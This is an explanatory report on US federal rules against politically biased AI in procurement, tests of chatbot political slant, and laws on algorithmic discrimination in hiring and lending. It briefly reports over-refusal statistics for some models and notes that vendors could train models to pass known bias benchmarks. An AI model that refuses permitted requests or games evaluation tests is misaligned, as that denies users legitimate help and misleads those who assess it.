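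The order sets out two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", a model must not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

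Trump calls DEI "one of the most pervasive and destructive" ideologies, and his definition of it covers very different things. It includes suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how often people of a given race or sex appear in a model's outputs, and discriminating by race or sex. It also includes the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

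A developer who removes a penalty for Black men's names from résumé scores does nothing the order forbids, because the penalty is racial discrimination. A model that invents history would break the truth-seeking principle even if the order never mentioned DEI. The concepts the order lists, such as unconscious bias, are harder to deal with. Unconscious bias is partly a testable hypothesis, and a model asked about it has to describe the evidence to answer truthfully. The order gives no way to tell when such an answer stops informing the user and starts incorporating an ideology.

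The allowance for disclosure is also unclear. Trump told his budget office to let vendors meet the transparency requirement by publishing a model's system prompt, specifications or test results. That covers judgments a developer builds in on purpose. But the ban on manipulating answers in favour of dogmas has no exception for disclosure, so a vendor can't be sure that a model with a disclosed commitment to DEI would qualify.

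### The budget office's memo

In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Russell Vought (2025), the director of the Office of Management and Budget, told agencies how to apply the order. His memo, known as M-26-04 and dated 11 December 2025, repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". It covers every language model an agency buys, whatever the agency uses it for. Agencies need only follow it for image generators where practicable, although the order's leading example was an image generator.

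Every vendor of a language model must supply four things:

- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which summarises training, known risks and test scores;
- guidance for users;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

This requires little of the large developers, which already publish system cards. An agency can ask for more, depending on how it plans to use the model. Vought lists system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, training steps that affect factual accuracy, any training done abroad, and changes made by a reseller. Agencies can also ask for the methods and results of bias tests. Vought's example is a set of paired prompts on political topics.

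One item on the list lets an agency ask about any change a vendor made to comply with the regulations of a government other than the US federal government. That would include corrections for discrimination made to comply with Colorado or European Union law. The memo doesn't prohibit such corrections, but a vendor may hesitate to make one if it then has to report it to a customer that regards those laws as a source of ideological bias.

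The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, objected to a similar demand in a draft contract clause. Companies that sell worldwide often make one design choice to comply with laws in several places, satisfy customers and follow good practice. They would struggle to say which government's rules led to each change.

Vought says agencies should, where practicable, avoid making a vendor hand over sensitive technical data such as a model's weights, the numbers set by training. Agencies lose little without the weights, since nobody can read a political position from billions of numbers. An agency learns more from the model's instructions and answers.

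From the date of the memo, new solicitations had to include its requirements. Agencies should add them to existing contracts where practicable, and before extending a contract at the latest. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures and give staff a way to report outputs that break the principles. National security systems are exempt, though Vought encourages agencies to apply the memo to them where they can. The order has no expiry date, but the memo expires after two years, in December 2027, unless the budget director decides otherwise.

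### How the Energy Department applies it

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), dated 8 May, instructs the department's contracting officers to put a clause into contracts. In the clause, the contractor promises that its system will, by default, "not systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint."

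The department's clause is broader than the order's rule for developers, which covers only judgments they encode intentionally. A model that picked up a political lean from internet text would not break the order's rule, but it could break the clause. The difference resembles the one between disparate treatment and disparate impact. The department judges chatbots' politics by their effects, although the administration it belongs to objects to judging hiring models that way.

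Although the rule was written against "woke AI", in this department it requires contractors to test for "systematic ideological, demographic, or viewpoint bias", with paired prompts where feasible, and to check every year that the system still complies. Before buying a system, the office that wants it must assess its implications for civil rights and decide what bias testing it needs.

If the department finds a serious failure, it sends the contractor written notice. The contractor then has a set period to submit and carry out a plan to correct the problem at its own expense. If that fails, the department can withhold payment, suspend some of the system's functions, record the failure in the contractor's performance history or move to terminate the contract. But the clause sets no score a model must reach, so a contractor can't know in advance how much slant the department will tolerate.

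The clause applies only where AI is a predominant part of the purchase. It also excludes management and operating contracts, under which companies and universities run the national laboratories. The Department of Energy said that applying the policy to research was too complex for now and promised further guidance.

### How the wording softened

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many other agencies use, had more trouble writing its clause. The law firm Baker Botts noted that the March 2026 draft named diversity, equity and inclusion as examples of prohibited dogmas. The firm warned that testing models for demographic bias, which state laws increasingly require of companies, might be reclassified as ideological content.

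GSA published a revised draft in June and received more than 75 comments. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that the software company Palantir asked the agency to withdraw the rule. A coalition of contractors said that many of them resell or build on models made by others and so "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality".

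The Business Software Alliance argued that "neutral" and "nonpartisan" are too vague to turn into technical measures. It also saw a contradiction, because the draft told contractors to reduce bias while the neutrality principle seemed to stop them from filtering outputs. It objected, too, that the government could judge models with its own benchmarks and disclose those benchmarks only if it took action against a vendor. GSA could publish the method and the pass mark but keep the questions secret, so that vendors couldn't train their models to pass them.

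The final clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026, is much milder. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that it drops the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments and most references to "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. If the government ends an order because of a contractor's failure, the contractor's share of the removal costs can't exceed 25 per cent of the order's value. The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and can suspend them at any time.

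Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, reacted to the changes with "Hallelujah." She told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that they reflect how unworkable the requirement is, both technically and contractually. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias but worries that officials could label any content they dislike "ideological" and refuse to work with the model's maker.

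The order remains in force despite GSA's retreat. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that on 20 October a Pentagon official reminded buyers that compliance is mandatory and gave them templates for documents and contract terms. Pentagon offices can adapt the templates to the risk of each purchase.

There appears to be no public case of an agency refusing or ending a contract under the order. The closest case is the instruction to all federal agencies in early 2026 to stop using Anthropic's models. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* explains that this followed a dispute over whether the Pentagon could use the models for "all lawful purposes", not a finding that they were biased. The rule's effects so far are therefore paperwork and whatever changes vendors have made to avoid trouble.

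### Testing with political questions

The oldest way to measure a model's politics is to give it a questionnaire written for people. The model agrees or disagrees with statements, and the researcher uses its answers to place it on a left-right scale. The think tank Brookings gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that, apart from Grok, they had not changed much in response to the shift in Washington's politics.

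Questionnaires are cheap and easy to repeat. But they make a model choose from fixed answers, while someone who asks a chatbot about gun control usually gets several paragraphs. A model that would normally explain both sides may look partisan when it can only reply "agree" or "disagree".

Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, tested models for the Washington Post. He asked each model more than two dozen open-ended political questions and asked for answers of no more than 30 words. A reporter marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. Each model answered every question five times, and the share of left- and right-leaning arguments stayed fairly stable.

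OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers and only right-leaning ones once. For example, it favoured abolishing the electoral college and raising taxes on the wealthy. Google's Gemini presented both sides more than 90 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 presented only the left-leaning side in 43 per cent of its answers and both sides in the rest, according to The Decoder.

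Models sold as an alternative to liberal chatbots leaned left too. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but still gave wholly left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab advertises as built on conservative principles, made a left-leaning argument twelve times as often as a right-leaning one. These results suggest that developers can't easily remove a lean even when they want to.

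OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings. Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room to give context than the word limit allowed. The limit probably made some models look more one-sided than they are in ordinary use, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini had the same limit and usually included both sides.

The small number of questions matters more for exact comparisons. If a model gives one-sided answers to 13 of 30 randomly sampled political questions, the 95 per cent interval for its overall rate of one-sided answers runs from roughly 26 to 61 per cent. The Post's questions were not a random sample, so the test does not justify even this range. The test is good evidence of a large difference between OpenAI's model and Gemini, but not of small differences between other models.

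### Paired prompts and even-handedness

A paired test of political slant works like the résumé tests, except that the political side changes instead of the name. A researcher might ask a model for one essay supporting a Republican health policy and another supporting the Democratic one, then compare them. If one essay has three detailed paragraphs and the other a few bullet points, the model has treated the sides unequally.

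Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) describes the best-documented test of this kind. The company wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics and nine types of task, such as essays, stories, analysis and jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers in each pair were equally helpful, with similar depth and strength of evidence. It also checked whether each answer acknowledged opposing views and whether the tested model refused to respond.

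| Model | Even-handedness | Tested with a system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

Llama 4 also refused most often, in 9 per cent of cases. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46 per cent of its answers, more than any other model.

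Claude graded both itself and its competitors, which is an obvious weakness, so Anthropic repeated part of the grading with GPT-5. The two graders agreed on 92 per cent of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other on only 85 per cent. Because Claude and GPT-5 disagreed on 8 per cent of pairs, the differences of one to three points among the top four models mean very little, and Anthropic treats those models as similar.

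The graders differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on whether the grader counts such an answer as unequal treatment.

The system prompts also affect the comparison. Claude's included instructions to be politically even-handed, and Anthropic found that such instructions can make a substantial difference. An agency that builds its own service on Claude, with its own system prompt, could get a different result, so a test of the finished service is more useful to a buyer than a score for the model.

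A single percentage also doesn't show which side the model treated worse. With 1,350 pairs, an even-handedness score of 89 per cent means that about 149 pairs are uneven. If 75 of those favour the left and 74 the right, the model is inconsistent but has almost no slant. If all 149 favour the left, the slant is 11 points. To judge whether a model is partisan, a purchasing officer therefore needs the difference between the two counts, as in the résumé tests, as well as the share of even pairs.

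OpenAI had announced its own results a month before Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that OpenAI found less political bias in GPT-5 than in any of its earlier models. But a model can improve on earlier ones and still have a considerable slant, as the Post's later test of OpenAI's model suggests.

Newer models score near the top of the scale. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave its three Claude 5.5 models 99 per cent for even-handedness in October 2026. The site, which is run by software, then tested two of them on 36 mirror-prompt pairs of its own, using a judge from another company, and they passed 34 to 36 pairs. Repeated questions revealed stronger signs of unequal treatment in OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna.

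Thirty-six pairs are too few to confirm the 99 per cent figure. A model that treated only 94 per cent of pairs evenly would still pass at least 34 of the 36 about 63 per cent of the time.

High scores on paired prompts are consistent with the Post's results, because the two tests measure different behaviour. Claude may write equally good essays for and against a policy when asked for both, but give only the case for it when asked in one sentence whether the policy is a good idea. A model's political neutrality can depend on the task, just as models that reject stereotypes when asked directly can still score applicants unequally. An agency that wants a chatbot to answer the public's questions should therefore test it with ordinary questions as well as requests for matching essays.

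### Choosing the middle

Any left-right scale needs a zero point, and somebody has to choose it. Suppose a model takes a ten-statement quiz and always sides with the majority of Americans. If the majority takes the left-leaning position on six statements and the right-leaning position on four, the model scores left of centre. If the quiz's author replaces three of those six with statements on which the majority leans right, the model scores right of centre, even though it still sides with the majority every time.

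In the Post's test, OpenAI's model argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades, so that answer was both left-leaning and out of step with the public. On another question, the left-leaning answer could easily be the majority view. The political centre also differs between countries. The Post counted support for single-payer health care, in which the government pays for everyone's treatment, as left-leaning, but that system is the status quo in Canada.

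Presenting both sides still requires someone to decide which questions have two sides. The Post asked models whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, and only Gemini offered an argument for conquest. Its answer would score highest on a test that rewards balance, though many people would call it the worst answer. Scholars whom Schaul cites argue that a middle position is still a position, and that it tends to help whichever side is already stronger.

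Balance can also conflict with the truth. A model asked for research showing that a higher minimum wage reduces employment, and then for research showing that it doesn't, can find serious work on both sides. But the evidence is heavily against the claim that vaccines cause autism, so equally strong answers for and against it would mislead. The order's truth-seeking principle requires unequal answers in that case. The Energy Department's clause bans disfavouring any "viewpoint" and doesn't specify whether truth-seeking or balance takes priority.

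Researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth tried to use public opinion to define the political centre, asking a representative sample of 10,000 Americans whether models' answers seemed slanted. People preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their own party's views. On questions of value, developers therefore have a practical target, which is an answer that people on both sides accept as fair. This target works poorly for questions of fact, because people can agree that a false answer sounds balanced.

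Anthropic concedes that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias". Researchers can still show that one model gives one-sided answers far more often than another, or that a new version leans less than the old one, without settling where the exact centre is. But a pass mark that decides whether a company gets paid is much harder to justify.

### The case for the rule and the case against it

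Defenders of the rule can argue that the government, like any buyer, may set requirements for what it buys. An agency can specify how a chatbot should treat political questions, just as it specifies the range of a vehicle or the security of a database. The government also has a stronger reason than most buyers to want neutrality, because someone asking an agency about a benefit has to use the chatbot the agency chose, while a private customer who dislikes a chatbot's politics can use another.

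The defenders' other argument is that hidden steering is wrong whatever its direction, because the user can't correct for it. An experiment at the University of Washington supports this concern. Democrats and Republicans made political decisions with help from an ordinary, a liberal or a conservative version of ChatGPT. In both parties, people who used a biased version were more likely to lean towards its politics than people who used the ordinary one. A slant in a widely used government service could therefore influence people who don't share it.

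This is a good argument for disclosure and for testing for slant in both directions, but it doesn't justify naming only one ideology, as Trump did with DEI. Vought's memo and the Energy Department's clause are easier to defend on this point, because their neutrality rules apply equally to a model that favours conservatives.

Critics worry most about how the rule affects people outside the government. Training a large model is expensive, so a developer usually sells the same one to many customers. If it fears losing federal work and doesn't know exactly what the government will test, its safest course is to change the model for everyone. Students and doctors who have never dealt with a federal agency would then get answers adjusted to satisfy the government. The purchasing condition would have the same effect as a regulation that Trump said he was hesitant to impose.

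Trump wanted the order's effect to spread. When he signed it, he encouraged "all American companies to join us in rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

But a vendor can satisfy a federal customer without retraining its model, by writing a separate system prompt for the government's version. Vought's memo lists customisable instructions among the controls an agency can ask about. If instructions aren't enough to meet the contract, the vendor has to change the model itself, and maintaining two versions would cost more than changing the one it sells to everybody.

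There is little evidence so far that the rule has changed the models the public uses. The Post still found that OpenAI's model leaned strongly to the left three months after the deadline for agencies to have procedures in place. Grok did change, but its owner had set out to make it less liberal anyway. Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's publicity about neutrality to the administration's campaign against "woke AI", but the company had been training Claude on traits such as political fairness since early 2024, well before the order. Political pressure may have affected what companies measure and publish more than how their models answer.

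Outside researchers could check for a change by asking successive versions of each model the same political questions, without a system prompt, and comparing developers that sell to the government with those that don't. If only the federal suppliers' models changed their answers, the critics would have much stronger evidence that the government's terms were affecting what other users get.

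## Laws that require developers and users to prevent discrimination

The federal purchasing rule applies only to companies that sell to the government, but anti-discrimination laws apply to other businesses too. Under some of these laws, employers and lenders can be sued over unequal outcomes. Others require a company to test a model before using it, publish an audit, inform the people it assesses or let them appeal to a human. A company can comply with several of these laws while its model still puts one group at a disadvantage.

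### Answering for unequal outcomes

The US Supreme Court accepted the idea of disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A power company in North Carolina required a high school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better jobs. 34 per cent of white men and 12 per cent of Black men there had finished high school. The company could not show that the requirements measured ability to do the work, and white employees hired earlier without diplomas were doing it well. The Court ruled against the company without finding that it had meant to discriminate.

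Congress wrote the disparate-impact rule into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, in 1991. An applicant must identify a particular practice and prove that it caused the disparity. If the parts of a hiring process can't be separated for analysis, the applicant can challenge the process as a whole, which helps when a model combines hundreds of inputs. But the applicant still needs selection rates for each group, and usually only the employer or its vendor has them.

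The employer then has to prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". A client of pymetrics would need evidence that the games predict performance in that job, and showing that applicants resemble current staff might not be enough. Amazon would have had no defence for its abandoned recruiting tool, because the tool's results were almost random. If the employer proves its case, the applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

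An employer doesn't break the law merely because its selection rates differ between groups. It can keep a model that predicts performance well if no alternative meets its needs with a smaller gap. The defence is easier in age cases, where the employer need only show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. Someone who proves disparate impact but not intent under Title VII can get back pay and a court order against the practice, but not punitive damages or damages for distress.

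The legality of a correction can also depend on when it is made. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. The Court added that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to be fair to everyone. An employer that compares models before it scores any applicants thus faces less legal risk than one that discards a model after seeing who passed.

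### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". It told agencies to give enforcement a low priority and told the attorney general to start repealing regulations that impose such liability. Trump argues that employers who fear lawsuits over statistical disparities will balance their hiring by race. Employers do have an incentive to do this, because proving that a test is job related costs money and quietly adjusting who passes may not, even though the adjustment is illegal.

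Federal agencies then moved away from disparate impact. In September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which investigates workers' complaints, told its staff to close pending charges that relied on disparate impact alone. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations for organisations it funds, such as police forces. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's change to its credit rule and the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion that the 1978 hiring guidelines are unconstitutional were part of the same shift.

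A rejected job applicant can still sue, because the rule is in the statute, but she loses the help of an agency that could demand records she can't get herself. A resident who objects to a police force's face recognition program is worse off. The Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals can't sue to enforce the disparate-impact regulations for recipients of federal money, so only an agency can enforce them.

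In September 2026 fourteen state attorneys general, including that of Massachusetts, responded with their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They wrote that neither the president nor federal agencies can "rewrite laws passed by Congress", and that state laws against disparate impact also remain in force. They are right that an executive order cannot rewrite a statute. But their guidance creates no new obligations, and a court could still accept the constitutional objection. Until one does, an employer or lender that stops testing its models is taking a considerable risk, because it can face private suits and state enforcement now, and possibly federal enforcement under a later administration.

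### Mobley v. Workday

The most important test of disparate impact law against an AI company is a private suit by Derek Mobley against Workday, a supplier of personnel software. Mobley says he was turned down for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools. He sued in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday was not his prospective employer, but in 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent.

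In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which people have to opt into. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, she reasoned that common evidence could show whether the system has a disparate impact on applicants over 40, even if employers gave its recommendations different weight. Workday had objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. The court authorised a notice to potential members. Wiggins Childs' *Federal court authorizes notice in lawsuit challenging AI hiring software* (2026), a press release from lawyers in the case, gives the deadline to join as 7 March 2026.

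The day before that deadline, Lin ruled that federal age discrimination law lets job applicants as well as employees bring disparate impact claims. HR Dive (2026) reports that two federal appeals courts supported Workday's position, and that Workday argued Congress had tried and failed to amend the law to cover applicants. The EEOC's longstanding view that applicants are covered persuaded Lin, although the agency had stopped pursuing disparate impact claims several months earlier.

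The latest major ruling came on 22 June 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), Judge Lin allowed claims under California law even for applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software uses proxies for disability, such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

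None of these rulings establishes that Workday's software discriminates. The company calls the allegations false, and told reporters that its technology "looks only at job qualifications" and that it tests its products for harm to protected groups. The test results would be relevant evidence, but leaving race or age out of the inputs would not settle much, because a gap in employment can count as a job qualification and also be a proxy for illness.

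### What Colorado repealed and what it kept

Colorado's 2024 law, Senate Bill 24-205, was meant to make companies prevent discrimination, rather than leave people to sue after being harmed. It applied to "high-risk" systems, which affect decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. The law required developers and the businesses that use their systems, known as deployers, to take reasonable care to avoid "algorithmic discrimination".

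*The Colorado AI Act*, a guide from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes the law's definition of "algorithmic discrimination", which covers "unlawful differential treatment or impact". When Trump criticised the law in his December 2025 order, he quoted the phrase without the word "unlawful". Without that word, the law seems to prohibit every difference between groups, but the definition did not cover differences that a business could justify under existing law.

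Colorado's law never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations, and National Law Review reports that he urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect. They instead postponed its start from February to June 2026. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) recounts that Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 and that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. On 14 May, Polis signed a replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

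| Duty | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Developers and deployers | None |
| Risk management programme | Deployers | None |
| Impact assessment | Yearly, and within 90 days of a modification | None |
| Documentation from developer to deployer | Yes | Yes |
| Notice that a system is in use | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | Yes, with the main reasons | Yes, within 30 days |
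| Correction of personal data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | Where technically feasible | Where commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the violation |

The new act covers any technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a decision about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services. Suppose an accountant in Denver applies for a job and the employer's model scores her 41 out of 100. The employer must have posted a notice that it uses such a tool. If it rejects her, it has 30 days to give her a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's role in it, and to explain her rights. She can find out what kinds of data the tool used and where they came from. If the tool wrongly recorded her licence as expired, she can have that corrected,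 but not the score itself, because the act exempts opinions, predictions and scores.

She can also ask for a human review. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, and must consider the primary evidence rather than simply defer to the tool.

These rights work best against mistakes about one person and do much less about a pattern across a group, because a rejected applicant's letter doesn't show how often the model rejects women or people over 40. The hospital program that underestimated Black patients' needs used accurate cost records, so no patient could have corrected them. A yearly impact assessment would have had a better chance of finding the problem. The new act's notice and appeal duties would mostly not apply to such a program, because the act exempts most health care organisations except when they hire.

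The act does keep liability for discrimination. A court can hold a developer or deployer responsible under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws, and must divide the fault between them. If the developer is 40 per cent at fault for a $100,000 loss and the employer 60 per cent, the developer's share is ordinarily $40,000. A contract clause that shifts the cost of one party's discrimination to the other is void. The act thus settles for Colorado whether a court can hold a developer responsible at all, a question that took Mobley more than a year of litigation. But a developer is liable only for uses that it intended, advertised or contracted for.

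Complying with the notice rules is not a defence to a discrimination claim. Only the attorney general can enforce those rules, and the act does not create a new right for individuals to sue over missing notices. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one employee's time.

### The fight over Colorado's rules

The attorney general has to adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027, the day the act takes effect. His office filed a first draft on 11 August 2026, issued a revised one on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October.

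The act requires a description of the decision but not the reasons for it. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) could restore some of what the legislature left out by also requiring the principal reasons. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* notes that a generic reference to "internal policies" would not be enough.

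Business groups object to the cost, the vagueness and the timing. Their fullest statement is a letter from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, by Crenshaw (2026), *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. He complains that companies will see the final rules only shortly before they must comply, and that the state has published no estimate of what compliance will cost. The attorney general's office has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw points out that this promise isn't binding. He asks for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules. That seems fair for the detailed requirements, though companies have known the act's main duties since May.

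His strongest objection is to the draft's test for whether a tool influenced a decision. The test presumes influence if the decision-maker reviewed the tool's output about the person and the outcome was consistent with it. Suppose a tool recommends rejecting 70 per cent of applicants, and a recruiter who sees its advice but ignores it also rejects 70 per cent, on unrelated grounds. By chance, the tool will have recommended rejecting about 70 per cent of the applicants the recruiter rejects. The test would presume that the tool influenced all of those rejections, even though the recruiter ignored it.

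Supporters of the presumption reply that the employer can rebut it, for instance with records of an independent review, which only the employer has. Without a presumption, an employer could avoid the act by having someone click "approve" on every recommendation. An employer that wants better evidence could hide the tool's advice from recruiters for a random sample of applicants. If recruiters reject 70 per cent of applicants with or without the advice and choose the same kinds of people, the tool probably has little effect.

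Crenshaw is less persuasive on human review. He writes that the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision, but it also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence, understand the tool's limitations and not default to its output. His point about data sources is better, because the draft would make deployers name each data broker, school or former employer that supplied information, including indirect sources they may not know about.

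Consumer groups think the draft is too weak. EPIC, a privacy organisation, told the hearing that many of the rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility for harm. Both sides can be right, because a rule can require a lot of paperwork and still let companies easily avoid their most important duties.

### Other state rules and New York's audits

Illinois has a more direct law, House Bill 3773. Since January 2026, it has banned employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in decisions such as hiring, promotion or dismissal. It also bans them from using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group, and requires them to tell workers when they use AI for these decisions. The postcode rule would stop an employer from doing what the lender in the earlier example did, but most models have other proxies available, so the general ban on discriminatory effects is more important.

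California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, apply existing law to automated systems. They don't require employers to test for bias, but if a worker sues, the court can consider whether the employer tested, how good and recent the test was, and what the employer did about the results. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years.

California also has privacy rules on automated decisions, which take effect on 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's act. California's rules apply only to larger companies and others that handle a lot of personal data, and only when a tool substantially replaces human judgment. These companies must generally let people opt out or appeal to a human reviewer. Hiring tools that only assess ability to do the job are exempt, provided they work and don't unlawfully discriminate. The privacy rules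 therefore give employers who want to use this exemption a reason to test for bias.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforceable since July 2023, forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects candidates by sex, by race and by the combination of the two or, if the tool scores candidates, how often each group scores above the median. The employer must publish a summary of the audit, and must notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation.

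The law doesn't require a tool to pass its audit. An employer can publish results showing that Black applicants advance at half the rate of white applicants and keep using the tool, although anyone who sued could use those results as evidence. The audit also doesn't cover age or disability, so it would miss the penalty for older applicants that Bone and colleagues found. An auditor may pool data from several employers, which can hide failures in particular jobs, as the overall figures for pymetrics did.

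Few employers have published the audits or notices that New York City's Local Law 144 requires. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool qualifies. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has decided that its tool is exempt, or has no tool.

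The city's enforcement has been weak. The agency responsible reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The New York State Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, according to the comptroller's December 2025 report. The agency had received only two complaints in two years, which is unsurprising if candidates can't tell when an employer should have sent them a notice.

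### The European Union

European law prohibits indirect discrimination, its equivalent of disparate impact, in employment and several other areas. The AI Act adds duties that a company must meet even if no one has complained. These duties apply to high-risk systems, which include those used for recruitment, credit scoring, school admissions and access to public benefits.

Article 10 requires a developer to examine its training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. It must pay particular attention to feedback loops, in which a model's outputs become its later inputs. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors. Other articles require human oversight, documentation and accuracy testing. Deployers have duties too, and public bodies,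 lenders and some insurers must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use certain systems. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 10 doesn't specify a fairness measure or a maximum gap between groups. A developer could collect perfectly representative data and still predict the wrong outcome, as the hospital program did, unless it examines what the labels measure as well as who is in the data. The Act leaves much of this to technical standards, and most developers of high-risk systems for hiring or credit will assess their own compliance.

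A company can't check for racial bias without data on race, which European privacy law normally forbids it to process. The restriction also covers health, religion and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. The AI Act therefore let developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They had to restrict access to the data, not pass it to others, and delete it once they had corrected the bias. The US has no comparable general ban, but it also gives no comparable permission to lenders who guess race from surnames and addresses.

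The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). It changed the timetable for those duties, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that it also extended the legal basis for processing data to detect bias. The European Commission had proposed extending that basis to deployers and to systems that aren't high-risk. Including deployers is useful for employers, since a model that treats groups equally in the developer's tests may not do so on the employer's own applicants.

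The duties for standalone high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than first planned, and those for systems built into products on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that companies needed standards and guidelines that weren't ready. The delay addresses the complaint that companies can't comply with a phrase like "sufficiently representative" before anyone has explained it. But a hiring model that reaches the market before the deadline is generally exempt unless its developer later changes the design significantly, so the delay gives companies sixteen more months to sell models that Article 10 may never cover.

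### Whether the laws reduce discrimination

Nobody has shown that any of these AI laws has reduced discrimination. Colorado's first law never took effect, its second hasn't taken effect yet, and the EU's high-risk duties don't begin for another year. The rules in Illinois and California have been in force for little more than a year at most. The evidence from New York covers whether employers publish audits, not whether qualified applicants from any group are hired more often.

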